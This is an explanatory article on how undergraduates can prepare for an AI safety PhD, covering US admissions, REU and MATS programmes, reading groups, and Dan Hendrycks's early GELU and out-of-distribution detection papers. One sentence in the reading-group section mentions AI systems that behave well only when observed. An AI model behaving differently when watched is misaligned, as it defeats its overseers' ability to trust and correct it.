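# Undergraduate machine learning research as preparation for a PhD in AI safety

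## How machine learning PhD admissions work, and the advice that follows

AI safety is research meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Most of the technical work uses machine learning (ML), in which computer systems learn from data, and many of its leaders have a PhD in ML or a related field. The usual advice to students who hope to join them is to do ML research as undergraduates, in a professor's lab, a summer programme or a safety fellowship (a fixed-term scheme that pairs newcomers with mentors on a project), and to publish before applying for a PhD. Students may learn what the field is about in a reading group, where members discuss AI safety texts without producing research, but this gives an admissions committee very little to judge.

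The advice rests on a claim about admissions, chiefly in the United States, that committees want evidence that an applicant can do research, and that high marks are poor evidence of it. Hewitt wrote in *Undergrad to PhD, or not*, soon after his own applications, that PhD programmes "are looking for folks who can do research", whereas master's programmes want people who will do well in classes and pay tuition. Gleave (2020), then a PhD student at Berkeley who had taken part in admissions, thought that research experience decides entry to a top programme, and that the odds are "largely predetermined" by the time a student writes the application (*Careers in Beneficial AI Research*).

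An informal plan from about 2021 for undergraduates interested in ML safety budgets fifty hours a week for four years, or roughly 10,000 hours. It recommends spending the first year on linear algebra, probability, multivariable calculus and programming, then learning deep learning (ML with many-layered neural networks), and then taking graduate courses that include a research project. Students would also spend two summers on research, preferably under different supervisors, so that both can write strong recommendation letters. The plan advises them to drop double majors, time-consuming clubs and difficult courses irrelevant to research, or at least postpone them until the fourth year, when new research comes too late to help much. The author calls these remarks off-the-cuff and hopes that some students will depart from them.

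### What the degree is, and why a safety researcher might want it

In computer science, an American PhD is closer to a junior research job than to a course. The student pays no tuition and receives a stipend, which was about $30,000 before tax for the academic year in 2022, according to *Getting a Computer Science PhD in the USA* (2021–22) by Krishnamurthi, a professor at Brown University. He gives six years as the typical length and estimates that a professor must raise roughly $300,000 to support one student for five years. Hewitt, who counts tuition and fees as well as the stipend, arrives at $410,000. These sums explain much of the selection process, because a professor who has to find the money is in effect hiring, and wants some sign that the student will produce research.

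A PhD appeals to safety researchers for the jobs it opens and the training it provides. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (Rogers-Smith, 2022) distinguishes research leads, who choose the projects, from contributors, who carry them out, and observes that most leads had PhDs. At the time, DeepMind required a PhD for its research scientists but not for its research engineers. The guide cites a count of at least ten exceptions. Jan Leike, then on DeepMind's safety team, said in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) that the PhD itself is "not actually the thing we care about" and that what matters is the set of research skills that usually comes with it.

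People disagree about whether that package is worth the years it takes. Rogers-Smith thinks they differ mostly over how well PhDs teach the judgement that alignment research needs, and then over how soon they expect artificial general intelligence. If it is five years away, a PhD looks like a bad choice, because the student will probably do no useful work before it arrives. This is a bigger concern for a student who starts university in 2026, who would finish a six-year PhD in about 2036.

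Admission works differently outside the United States. According to Gleave, UK applicants are expected to approach a faculty member first, agree on a topic and submit a fairly detailed proposal of two or three pages, whereas an American statement of purpose only sketches interests. British PhDs can take as little as three years. Many countries, including in continental Europe, also expect a master's degree before the PhD, while American programmes take students straight from a four-year bachelor's. Leike followed the European route at first, with undergraduate study and a master's, then did a PhD in Australia. Students who do a master's first can use those years to produce a paper, so the calendar at the end of this section applies only to direct entry in the United States.

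### What happens to an application

*What to Know Before You Apply to Graduate School in Computer Science*, from Harvard's engineering school, says applicants usually submit a statement of purpose, transcripts, a CV and three recommendation letters. The letters are confidential and carry the most weight when the writer has supervised the applicant's research. For entry from autumn 2026, Iowa State University's *Ph.D. Application Requirements* also include a compulsory two-page research statement, which helps the committee judge how well the applicant is prepared for advanced research. The GRE, a standardised test, matters less than it did. The University of Washington ignores it, and Georgia Tech's *Ph.D. CS Admissions Requirements* make it optional.

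American universities leave most of the admissions process to departments, so who reads the applications varies. In AI, according to Gleave, graduate students typically screen applications first, and the shortlist then goes to professors whom the applicant has named or who work on related topics. Krishnamurthi, who had read thousands of applications by 2021, describes professors as the main readers. A committee maintains standards and keeps the number of offers in line with funding, while individual faculty members or research groups very often choose among "their" applicants.

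Reviewers have little time for each application. One of Gleave's colleagues at Berkeley read 120 applications in 2020, spending an average of about eight minutes on each 20- to 30-page file, and suspected that most reviewers spent less. Gleave therefore tells applicants to mention any publication or major award in the CV, the statement and, if possible, the letters, because nobody can predict which part a reviewer will open first. This is one example from one department, but it shows why evidence that a stranger can understand quickly has such an advantage.

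A paper is evidence of that sort, but a letter has to explain the student's part in it. Krishnamurthi wants to know whether the student was an intellectual leader on the project or wrote a few scripts, which the list of authors doesn't show. He also warns against publishers who will print anything for a fee, since their papers don't fool admissions committees. Readers give more weight to praise from a professor whose standards they know than to the same words from a stranger, which puts students at little-known universities at a disadvantage. According to the 10,000-hour plan, letter writers for Berkeley also rated applicants on a scale from 4 to 7. Most writers' ratings averaged about 6, so a 6 did not make an applicant stand out.

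Advice differs on how many strong letters an applicant needs. The 10,000-hour plan calls for two, plus another good one. Harvard SEAS says a single exceptional letter about research can make a significant difference, and instructors or other mentors can write the rest. Krishnamurthi also accepts one in-depth letter supported by others.

Grades work mainly as a threshold. Gleave advises students to get good enough grades and spend the remaining time on research. He cited a minimum grade point average (GPA) of 3.6 out of 4 at Stanford, which he considered one of the stricter programmes. Georgia Tech calls 3.5 a desirable minimum. Krishnamurthi looks at relevant courses and the trend in grades, and forgives a bad start if the last years are strong. Hewitt's record fits that description, with two Cs in science and mathematics courses in one first-year semester, followed by better marks, though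 never the top of the class.

### How many papers?

Conference papers count most in ML. They are peer reviewed and appear in the main programme of a conference such as NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. Workshop papers are shorter or present earlier work, and they pass a lighter review for a one-day event attached to the conference. The first author is normally the person who did most of the work.

Several advisers have estimated how much published research an applicant needs, and each estimate applies to the year it was made. In 2018, Leike recommended at least one paper before applying. In 2020, Gleave wrote that entry to a top-five programme was extremely unlikely without at least one publication. In 2022, Rogers-Smith suggested that a "decent shot" at a top-20 programme required, very roughly, a first-author workshop paper plus a conference paper as about third author, and he set the bar higher for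 the top ten. More reassuringly, according to the 10,000-hour plan, from about 2021, only a handful of incoming PhD students have a first-author conference paper.

These statements are more compatible than they first appear, because Gleave gives a minimum for a very small group of programmes, while Rogers-Smith describes a record that makes success reasonably likely at a larger group. A student could meet the Rogers-Smith bar and still be among the majority who have no first-author conference paper. None of the advisers counted admitted students, and they had different programmes in mind, so the change in their advice from one paper in 2018 to two in 2022 doesn't show that the standard rose.

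These sources are also not independent of one another. Rogers-Smith acknowledges copying material from Gleave and from Dan Hendrycks, the safety researcher whose undergraduate record is the usual example of the advice working. Gleave thanks Hendrycks for feedback, so they agree partly because they read one another's drafts. Krishnamurthi, who is not part of this group, wrote that most undergraduates will have no meaningful research publication. He suggests that such students can reimplement and benchmark an algorithm from a paper, or prototype a follow-up to one. However, he was writing mainly about universities one tier below Stanford and Berkeley, and he warned that professors in AI were admitting students as if their university were a tier higher.

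More recent statements from departments also emphasize research. Harvard SEAS, in undated advice that was on its site in 2026, calls research experience "often the most important factor", and Iowa State's new research statement suggests a similar emphasis. Neither department asks for a set number of papers. The figures from 2020 and 2022 are still the most specific available, but they are old for a field that has grown so quickly.

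### Hard courses and high grades

The advisers disagree about coursework. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that students should generally choose harder courses over easier ones, and mathematics courses over applied ones, even when the mathematics seems remote from their plans. In *Advice for entering AI safety research*, Casper advises undergraduates not to make their classes difficult on purpose or strive for straight A's, writing, "It is papers, not grades that will get you far." He reports that as a student he thought he was the exception who could manage hard classes, top grades and excellent research together, but he did not succeed.

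Like Casper, the 10,000-hour plan generally advises against hard courses. It describes students who spend 25 hours a week, half of the plan's working week, on a famously difficult mathematics class and get a B+, which lowers their average. The plan makes exceptions for the first year, when a heavy load can teach discipline, and for anyone who means to work on ML theory. It warmly recommends graduate project courses, because professors grade them leniently and the projects give students practice in research.

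The plan is stricter than Casper about grades, though. It recommends a GPA of 3.8 if possible and warns that anyone below 3.6 will struggle. Four A's and a B average 3.8, so a student with that target needs mostly A's. The University of Washington sets no minimum GPA but reports an average of 3.8 among the PhD students it admits.

The advisers disagree partly because they were answering different questions. Leike was describing the ideal preparation for someone who wants to work on AI safety, and he recommended mathematics because of what a researcher needs to know. The plan's author was asking how to get into graduate school, and thought that application readers seldom study the list of courses. Harvard SEAS partly supports Leike, since it says that grades in advanced and relevant courses matter more than the overall GPA. A good grade in a demanding statistics or deep learning course probably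 serves both purposes. A very hard course far from the student's research is a more doubtful choice, and unless the student is heading into theory, the time it takes seems to me too great to ignore.

### How competitive entry is

The University of Washington's *Ph.D. Admissions* page reports more than 3,500 applicants a year for about 50 to 60 new computer science students, or one new student for every 60 or 70 applicants. The university must make more offers than that, since some people go elsewhere. National data come from several surveys that measure different things. The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs* and its companion overview, *Taulbee Survey 2025*, cover computing departments. Miller and Smith's *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations* covers all fields at 55 members of the Association of American Universities (AAU),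 a group of major research universities. Quinn's *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year* (2026) summarises a National Science Foundation survey.

| Measure | Coverage | Period | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhD applications | Computing, 125 departments | 2025 | 47,267 | Computing Research Association |
| PhD offers | Computing, 141 departments | 2025 | 5,955 | Computing Research Association |
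| New PhD students | Computing, 141 departments | 2025 | 3,140 | Computing Research Association |
| New PhD students | Computing, the same 119 departments in both years | 2024 to 2025 | 3,419 to 2,982 (down 12.8%) | Computing Research Association |
| New full-time graduate students, master's and PhD | Science, engineering and health | 2024 to 2025 | Down about 10% | Quinn |
| PhD offers | All fields, 55 universities | Autumn 2025 to autumn 2026 | Down 15% | Miller and Smith |
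| PhD applications | All fields, 55 universities | Autumn 2025 to autumn 2026 | Domestic up 3%, international down 21% | Miller and Smith |

Computing departments made at most about one offer for every eight applications in 2025. The true ratio is probably lower, because more departments reported offers than reported applications. Someone who applies to ten programmes is counted ten times, so their chance of getting into at least one is higher than this ratio.

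PhD applications to a fixed group of 63 departments that the Computing Research Association follows rose 78%, from 19,913 in 2022 to 35,490 in 2025, and most of the increase came from abroad. The number of new computer science PhD students in the same departments fell from a peak of 1,714 in 2021 to 1,446 in 2025. Foreign demand appears to have fallen since then, according to the AAU figures, but these cover every field, so it is unclear whether demand for computing fell too.

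Miller and Smith blame the fall in offers on uncertain federal research funding. They report that some universities now let departments admit a student only if they already have the money. Miller and Smith are AAU officials who argue for that funding, so they have an interest in this explanation, but it is consistent with how American PhDs are funded. Such cuts can reverse quickly. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences cut its PhD places by about half last year and will restore them to 80% of the historical level in the current cycle, according to *FAS to Restore Ph.D. Admissions to 80 Percent of Historical Levels* (Gerstein and Mahajan, 2026). The 80% figure is an average over many subjects, with no separate number for computer science. A student who will apply in 2029 should not read too much into the 2026 offers.

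There is much less evidence about ML alone. The computing survey does not separate ML applicants from the rest. In 2021 Krishnamurthi described AI fields as "absolutely flooded with applicants", an informed impression rather than a count. An anonymous applicant on The GradCafe's *Carnegie Mellon University* page quoted a 2024 rejection letter that put applications to the university's ML PhD at over 620 but did not give the number of offers. ML PhDs are very likely harder to get into than computing PhDs as a whole, but there isn't enough data here to estimate by how much.

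### A calendar for a student who starts in 2026

A student who begins a four-year degree in autumn 2026 and wants to start a PhD in autumn 2030 would have applications due in December 2029. The University of Washington's deadline is 15 December or the next business day, which would be Monday the 17th that year because the 15th is a Saturday. Decisions would come in mid-February 2030, and the student would have until 15 April to reply.

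On Hewitt's schedule, the student would contact letter writers in August 2029 and draft the statement in August and September. Work from that summer, the second of the two research summers, will reach the committee mostly through a supervisor's letter, because a conference paper takes too long. It might still become a workshop paper, since decisions for NeurIPS workshops usually come in early autumn.

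NeurIPS is likely to be the last major conference to announce decisions in time for December applications, if its deadline remains in May and its decisions in September. The paper therefore has to be ready by May 2029, at the end of the third year. A rejection in September would leave no time for another conference to decide before December. A student who can submit to ICML first, which has recently had a January deadline, can still try NeurIPS if the paper is rejected.

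A student who wants a paper for May 2029 needs to do research during the third year, and realistically to start in the summer of 2028. That summer matters more than the next one because it is the last in which research can contribute to a conference paper. Casper advises students to begin looking for summer places in November, and Hewitt advises them to write to professors late in the autumn term and again by February. For the summer of 2028, that means November 2027 to February 2028. By then the student should know enough deep learning to be useful to someone, which leaves the first year for mathematics and programming, and the summer of 2027 and the following autumn for deep learning. The 10,000-hour plan suggests that some students might begin research as early as the end of the first year, now that people learn ML younger.

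The schedule leaves little room for delay. Rogers-Smith concedes that publishing twice before the fourth year is difficult and depends partly on luck, and suggests that students who don't manage it spend a year or more as research assistants. Gleave thinks one or two such years are worthwhile for students who get no offer from a top group in their first round of applications. Krishnamurthi generally advises against going straight from college to a PhD in any case. He would rather see students work in industry until a technical problem frustrates them enough that they want to solve it. Applying in December 2030 instead would give the student in this example an extra year to turn the summer 2029 research into a paper.

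## What labs, summer programmes, safety fellowships and reading groups each provide

That schedule gives a student two summers and the surrounding terms for research. A professor's lab is the most likely place to earn a recommendation letter that an admissions committee will trust. The other routes are easier to enter, better paid or closer to AI safety, and many students will combine two or three routes.

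### A professor's lab

The easiest way to join a research group is through a course. A student who does a good final project in a graduate ML class has already shown the professor some work, and can ask to continue it over the summer. Another professor who taught the student may be willing to introduce them. Failing that, Gleave recommends studying a group's research in detail and sending a targeted message, because professors get far more generic emails than they can answer. PhD students and postdocs (researchers who have recently finished a PhD) reply more often, so he suggests emailing them first.

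In a targeted message, a student might write that they reran the main experiment from the group's latest paper, found a smaller effect on a second dataset, and would like to help work out why. They should also say how many hours they can work, such as fifteen a week in term and full time in summer. An offer of general programming help is probably less useful than it was in 2020, since AI systems now write much of the code that a lab might once have given to an undergraduate.

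Most of the daily work is with a PhD student. The undergraduate runs experiments, tracks down bugs, reads related papers and brings results to a weekly meeting. Third- and fourth-year PhD students are often the best to work with because they have usually published before, can use a co-author, and will probably still be there when the paper comes out. First-year students are still learning how to run a project.

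The professor still needs to know the undergraduate's work well enough to write the recommendation letter. Gleave advises students to get a professor to take them on officially and to meet regularly. A professor who has only seen the student's name on a draft can't explain who noticed the flaw in the experiment or who proposed the fix. The PhD student can supply some of those details, but the professor can describe the work first-hand if the undergraduate presents their own results at group meetings.

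A student can judge a supervisor fairly well before joining. The group's papers from the last two years show whether it publishes at the main ML conferences and whether undergraduates are co-authors. The professor's availability is harder to judge from outside, so it helps to ask current members how often the professor meets undergraduates, who would supervise the project from week to week, and what happened to the last few undergraduates who joined. A famous professor with no free time may be a worse choice than a new one who needs the paper and will meet every week, although a recommendation letter from the famous professor would count for more.

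Beginners should usually start on someone else's idea, because they don't yet know which questions other people have answered or which will take three years. A PhD student's existing project comes with working code and a mentor who has a reason to care about the result. The beginner will be a middle author, so the recommendation letter's description of their contribution matters more. Students who want to publish should say so at the start, or they may spend a year maintaining software that never leads to a paper.

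Some labs treat undergraduates as free labour, and many have no interest in safety. Labs are also a poor place to learn engineering, according to Gleave, because advisers care mainly about research direction and fellow students are "at best adequate engineers". Students at universities with little ML research may have no suitable lab. They could look for a one- or two-year research assistant job elsewhere, or take a research-focused master's, which Gleave calls one of the simplest ways to get experience. He warns that PhD programmes then expect more, including some publications.

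### Research Experiences for Undergraduates

Students without a lab at their own university can apply to Research Experiences for Undergraduates (REU), a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF). NSF's *Research Experiences for Undergraduates (REU)* describes two kinds of grant. An REU Site brings a group of students to one institution to work on projects with a common theme. An REU Supplement adds money to a professor's existing research grant so that the professor can take on a student.

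NSF's REU Sites and Supplements are open only to US citizens, nationals and permanent residents, which excludes international students, even those at American universities. Students apply to each Site separately, and NSF does not help select them. Professors sometimes choose the student for a Supplement in advance, so an undergraduate who already works in a lab can ask whether the professor could request one.

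An REU Site typically takes about ten students, and most applications are due before 1 March, according to GW Libraries' *NSF Research Experiences for Undergraduates (REUs)*. For summer 2026, TACC's *Research Experience for Undergraduates*, at the University of Texas at Austin, offered a $6,300 stipend, housing, a $700 meal card and travel. Selected students could also get a grant to present their research at a conference.

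REU Supplements in computing have paid up to $8,000 per student per year, according to an archived NSF notice. From 15 April 2026, the Computing Research Association (CRA) funds Supplements for 16 NSF programmes, including Robust Intelligence, which covers much of NSF's AI research (King, *Computing Research Association (CRA) to fund REU Supplements Starting April 15, 2026*). A CRA scheme pays undergraduate researchers up to $8,000 for 400 hours, or $20 an hour, in four instalments that depend on milestones such as keeping a research journal.

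The main weakness of a Site is that it is short. Ten weeks is enough to learn how a research group works and perhaps to finish a poster, but rarely enough for a conference paper, and the mentor writing a recommendation letter has known the student for only one summer. A student who keeps working with the group by video call through the autumn has a much better chance of getting a paper and a stronger letter. The theme also matters, since many Sites have nothing to do with ML.

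#### Fewer places in 2025, and an uncertain 2027

*Funding Cuts Hit STEM Career Pipelines* (Zhang, 2025) reported that NSF had made 52 REU awards in 2025, compared with about 200 in every year since 2015, based on figures researchers posted on social media. The article appeared on 2 May, with five months of the fiscal year left, so the final count may have been higher. NSF also ended 15 grants for active REU Sites. Portland State University lost a three-year, $500,000 grant and had to turn away students it had already accepted.

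An NSF spokesman denied that the agency had cut the programme and said that it can usually fund only 25 to 30% of proposals in any year, according to News10NBC's *RIT's summer research program for undergraduates loses federal funding*. One Site at the Rochester Institute of Technology had won three grants in a row before losing its funding. Ordinary competition could explain that loss, but it could hardly explain a fall of nearly three quarters across the country unless the number of proposals had also fallen sharply.

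Site grants last three years, so a shortfall in one year's awards also affects later summers. If the roughly 150 missing awards were all for Sites, with eight to ten students each, there would be about 1,200 to 1,500 fewer places every summer from 2025 to 2027.

The programme continued into 2026. The federal grants listing for NSF's *Research Experiences for Undergraduates (REU)*, updated in August, gives 18 August 2027 as the next proposal deadline and an expected total of 1,350 awards worth $84.8 million. These figures include Supplements, so they are not comparable with the 52, and they are for a call NSF first posted in 2023. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* includes only $15 million for REU. NSF estimates that under the request it would support 8,300 undergraduates across all its activities, down from 30,700 in the 2025 plan.

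Congress may well refuse, since for 2026 it provided $8.75 billion for NSF when the administration had asked for $3.9 billion. But NSF can be slow to award the money it has. With days left in the fiscal year, it was over a billion dollars behind on grants, according to *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026). Students applying for summer 2027 should ask each Site whether its funding is confirmed, and have another plan if it isn't.

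#### Places outside the scheme

International students have fewer options. TACC said it might use other funding to sponsor one extra participant who doesn't meet the citizenship requirement. CRA's *DREU-QIS & AI 2026 Student Application*, which covers research placements in quantum information science and AI, is for undergraduates enrolled in a degree programme at a US institution.

Gleave's 2020 list of short research programmes includes some outside the United States, at Mila in Montreal, Imperial College London and Aalto University in Finland. It also includes American programmes outside the REU scheme, such as Carnegie Mellon's robotics summer programme and visiting places at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. The list is six years old, so applicants need to check that each programme still runs and whom it admits. Gleave adds that many groups are flexible about dates, and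 suggests asking about internships outside the summer.

### Safety fellowships and internships

A safety fellowship provides a mentor who works on AI safety, which most labs and REU Sites lack. MATS, a nonprofit that runs fellowships in AI alignment, security and governance, is among the largest. MATS's *Summer 2026* announced a June-to-August programme with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and extensions of six months or more for some fellows. The mentors and research groups came from organisations such as Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute.

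MATS pays far more than an REU Site. For summer 2027, it offers a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 worth of computing, free housing and food, and travel. It also covers the J-1 visa for exchange visitors to the US, which makes it one of the few well-funded summer options for students from abroad. The programme runs from 1 June to 20 August, and applications open on 17 December 2026. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, but the autumn 2026 cohort ran from 28 September to 4 December, during most students' term.

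Applying to MATS takes several months. For summer 2026, applicants filled out a general form by 18 January, which MATS expected to take an hour or two. Those who advanced then faced a mix of reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews, depending on the mentor, and heard the result between mid-March and early April. An undergraduate who has never done research will struggle to provide a useful reference, so for most students MATS makes more sense as a second research experience, after a year in a lab.

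SPAR matches newcomers with mentors on safety research. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley, has offered internships, as did the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford before it closed in 2024. Gleave argued that students in such internships learn what safety research looks like, and that those who impress the lab are more likely to get into it later.

#### Is the 2020 warning out of date?

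Gleave also warned that these two internships might prepare students less well for PhD applications than ordinary ML internships. He wrote that because safety was a new field, mentorship was often more limited and the work could be harder to publish. His warning about recommendation letters applied only to AI Safety Camp, where teams work on a project that a mentor has proposed. He thought the camp's mentors were fairly hands-off and often in a poor position to write letters, and he recommended it mainly to people already in a PhD programme.

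The complaint about publishing is the most outdated, since safety research clearly can lead to papers now. MATS counts more than 215 research publications in four years, with over 17,000 citations. Its call for the summer 2026 programme gave a lower figure of more than 150 papers from over 450 participants. However, these totals don't separate conference papers from preprints (papers posted without peer review), and several fellows may have co-written one paper, so the totals don't show how likely an undergraduate is to leave with a first-author paper.

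Mentors are also less scarce, at least at MATS. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports 98 fellows and 57 mentors, or 1.7 fellows per mentor. The ratio for 2026 is 1.2. A mentor with one fellow can still be too busy to meet, so an applicant should ask how many hours of mentoring to expect each week.

The concern about letters is still partly justified, because many MATS mentors work at companies or nonprofits, and a professor reading applications may not know their standards or how many students they have supervised. CHAI has an advantage because it belongs to a university. A fellow whose mentor is outside academia should try to find out early whether the mentor has written successful PhD letters, and should keep at least one professor as a referee. Extending the fellowship also helps, since a mentor can say much more about a fellow after nine months than after three.

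MATS also reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency or security. This is encouraging for someone who wants a job in the field, but it has little bearing on PhD admissions.

### Reading groups and taught courses

Almost any student can join a reading group. Groups typically meet for an hour or two a week, and an older student often facilitates. AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course of readings on AI risk, became a common model for university groups.

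Reading groups teach things that students often don't learn in a lab, such as why researchers worry about systems that behave well only when observed. A student who understands this can better choose a research problem and judge whether a proposed project is relevant to safety. Members also meet people to work with. Two of them might reproduce the main result of a paper they have just discussed, then show it to a PhD student and ask what to try next.

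Attending a reading group gives an admissions committee little to judge, because no researcher has watched the student deal with a failed experiment. A facilitator could write that the student read carefully and argued well, but that is also true of many people who would not enjoy research.

The Machine Learning Safety Scholars programme, which the Center for AI Safety ran online in summer 2022, was much more demanding. According to its project manager, Woodside, more than 450 people applied and just over 100 got in, most of them undergraduates. They spent two weeks on ML, three on deep learning and three on safety, then could do a final project. They also completed programming assignments and summarised research papers, giving a strength and a weakness of each. The stipend was $4,500 for the planned nine weeks, or $4,000 without the project.

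The programme seems to have taught its graduates a good deal. Among the 63 who finished, 62% rated the deep learning part "very useful", and 44 came to think AI safety was a more important problem, while one came to think it was less important. Students mostly did well on the final exam. They especially liked the paper summaries, and one wrote, "I felt like I was roleplaying as a researcher." A taught course can offer this kind of practice in reading and judging research, with known answers and a deadline.

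Only the graduates answered the survey, which they had to complete before receiving their final stipend. Another 41 students had dropped out. Some had assumed that the advertised 30 to 40 hours a week was an exaggeration, and Woodside's team suspected 19 students of plagiarism. Woodside also regretted not including more arguments against AI risk. A reading group whose members already agree with one another could easily have the same gap.

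In Woodside's data, about 29% of graduates had previously completed AGI Safety Fundamentals or a similar reading group, but this was not significantly related to their grades. Neither was a previous online ML course or advanced mathematics, which one would expect to help. The analysis covered only 63 people, all of whom had finished, so it could easily have missed a real benefit.

The programme suited people who needed to learn deep learning and some safety before they could be useful to a lab. Woodside thought that students who could already do research should usually not take it, and he was unsure how much the credential would mean to outsiders.

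### Choosing among them

A student with access to a good ML group should spend most of their available time in the lab and an hour or two a week in a reading group, where they can learn about safety from people who may know more about it than the lab does. An REU Site is most valuable to eligible students who have no such ML group nearby. A safety fellowship is a strong choice for the second research summer, because by then the student has the experience to get in and a professor who can write one of the recommendation letters.

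| Route | How students get in | Time and pay | What a committee can assess | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's lab | Course project, introduction or specific email | Part-time in term, full-time in summer; pay varies, with up to $8,000 for 400 hours under one CRA scheme | A detailed letter from a professor, and possibly a paper | Supervision varies, and the work may have no link to safety |
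| REU Site | Application to each Site, usually before March; US citizens, nationals and permanent residents only | About ten weeks, full-time; $6,300 plus housing at TACC in 2026 | A letter, and perhaps a poster or an early result | Short, with uncertain funding |
| Safety fellowship (MATS) | Application form, then tests, references and interviews | About 12 weeks in summer; $19,200 plus housing in 2027 | A research project, possibly a paper, and a mentor's letter | Hard to enter without experience; the mentor may be unknown to professors |
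| Reading group | Usually open to anyone interested | A few hours a week, unpaid | Very little, unless members go on to a project | No research output and no research supervisor |

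## Dan Hendrycks's undergraduate papers and what they show

Dan Hendrycks, who now directs the Center for AI Safety, is the usual example of the advice working. According to *Dan Hendrycks*, a biography from Schmidt Sciences, one of his funders, he finished his first degree at the University of Chicago in 2018 and his PhD at Berkeley in 2022, advised by Jacob Steinhardt and Dawn Song. People usually cite three of his early results: GELU, now a common component of neural networks; a simple way to detect when a model is probably wrong; and ImageNet-C, a test of how well image classifiers handle degraded images. He wrote the papers on the first two as an undergraduate, and ImageNet-C came out after he graduated.

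These dates are easy to get wrong. Hendrycks first posted the detection paper in October 2016, but the current copy gives him a Berkeley address, and only a footnote explains that he did the work at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC). Synced's *Gaussian Error Linear Unit Activates Neural Networks Beyond ReLU* (2020) dated GELU to 2018 and placed him at Berkeley, but the first version is from 27 June 2016 and lists him at the University of Chicago. His co-author on both papers, Kevin Gimpel, was a researcher at TTIC, which is next to the university. Some accounts describe Gimpel as a fellow student, which wrongly implies that two undergraduates did the work without supervision.

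### GELU

Each unit in a neural network adds up its weighted inputs to get a number, x, and applies an activation function to x. The function can't be a straight line, because a stack of purely linear layers can do no more than a single linear layer. In 2016 the usual choice was ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Hendrycks said in The Cognitive Revolution's *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks* that he distrusted ReLU's sharp corner at zero, since smooth functions had tended to prevail in machine learning, and looked for a natural way to round it off.

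The result, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) presented in *Bridging Nonlinearities and Stochastic Regularizers with Gaussian Error Linear Units*, is

GELU(x) = x · Φ(x)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a random draw from the standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) is no greater than x. For x = 1, Φ(x) is about 0.84, so GELU gives 0.84 where ReLU gives 1. For x = −1, Φ(x) is about 0.16 and GELU gives −0.16, where ReLU gives 0. Far from zero the two functions almost coincide: at x = 3, GELU gives 2.996.

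Hendrycks and Gimpel derived the formula by modifying dropout, a standard training technique that sets units to zero at random so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Dropout ignores the size of each unit's value. They made the probability depend on it, keeping a value x with probability Φ(x) and otherwise replacing it with zero. The average output is then Φ(x) · x + (1 − Φ(x)) · 0, which is GELU.

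The June version compared GELU with ReLU and a newer alternative, ELU, on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. Hendrycks and Gimpel added tests on tweets, recorded speech and a harder set of photographs to the version they submitted to the 2017 ICLR conference. The table gives the median error on test data over three to five runs.

| Task | GELU | ReLU | ELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech in tweets | 12.57% | 12.67% | 12.91% |
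| Recognising speech sounds | 29.3% | 29.5% | 29.6% |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 7.89% | 8.16% | 8.41% |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 20.74% | 21.77% | 22.98% |

GELU came first every time, but usually by very little. Its lead of a tenth of a percentage point on tweets would be weak evidence by itself, so the case for GELU rested on its winning across such different tasks. An undergraduate also had the resources to run these experiments, since they used small public datasets and required changing one function in a standard network.

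GELU never became a conference paper, and researchers still cite the preprint. BERT, Vision Transformers and GPT-3, which Schmidt Sciences names as models that use GELU, all appeared after Hendrycks had graduated. Synced wrote about it in January 2020 because recent discussions had revived interest in it. Researchers still use it, and *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) reports replacing ReLU with GELU in a system that learns to play Atari games. The people who read Hendrycks's PhD application in the winter of 2017–18 would have seen an unpublished paper with modest gains, so GELU's later success can't explain why he got in.

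Hendrycks describes GELU as capabilities work, meaning work that makes AI systems perform better, rather than safety research. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he wanted to write a paper before turning to safety, "just to show I can learn the ropes". It is fairly common for students in labs with no interest in safety to start this way. They learn to do research on whatever the supervisor can supervise, and choose their own problems afterwards.

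### Detecting mistakes and unfamiliar inputs

The second paper, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), was closer to safety. A classifier normally ends with a softmax, a function that turns the network's raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. These probabilities can be badly misleading. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, the predicted digit had an average probability of 91%.

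They found that the top probability was still useful for comparison, because it tended to be lower when the network was wrong or when the input was unlike its training data. Their method therefore flags an input if its top probability falls below a chosen threshold. It needs no retraining and almost no extra code.

They measured this without picking a threshold, by calculating the chance that a randomly drawn correctly classified example would get a higher top probability than a randomly drawn misclassified one. Guessing would score 50%. The method scored 93% on the ten-class photographs and 87% on the hundred-class ones. It also scored 95% at telling the ten-class photographs from pictures of scenes the network had never trained on, but it did much worse when the unfamiliar material was similar to the training data. For a network trained on newspaper text, it scored only 61% at picking out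 words from blogs.

Hendrycks and Gimpel reported these weak results openly and presented the method as a baseline for others to beat. They included a more complicated detector of their own that beat it on some tasks. In the introduction, they connected the problem to AI safety with the example of a medical system that makes a confident diagnosis when it should have asked a human to check.

ICLR accepted the paper for its 2017 conference, which gave Hendrycks a first-author conference paper by the end of his third year. By June 2017, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) had built on the method and, in one comparison, cut the share of unfamiliar images mistaken for familiar ones from 34.7% to 4.3%. An admissions reader that December could therefore have seen that outside researchers were using the work. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty,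 Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and calls the method hard to beat as a general-purpose baseline, but Hendrycks is a co-author of the survey.

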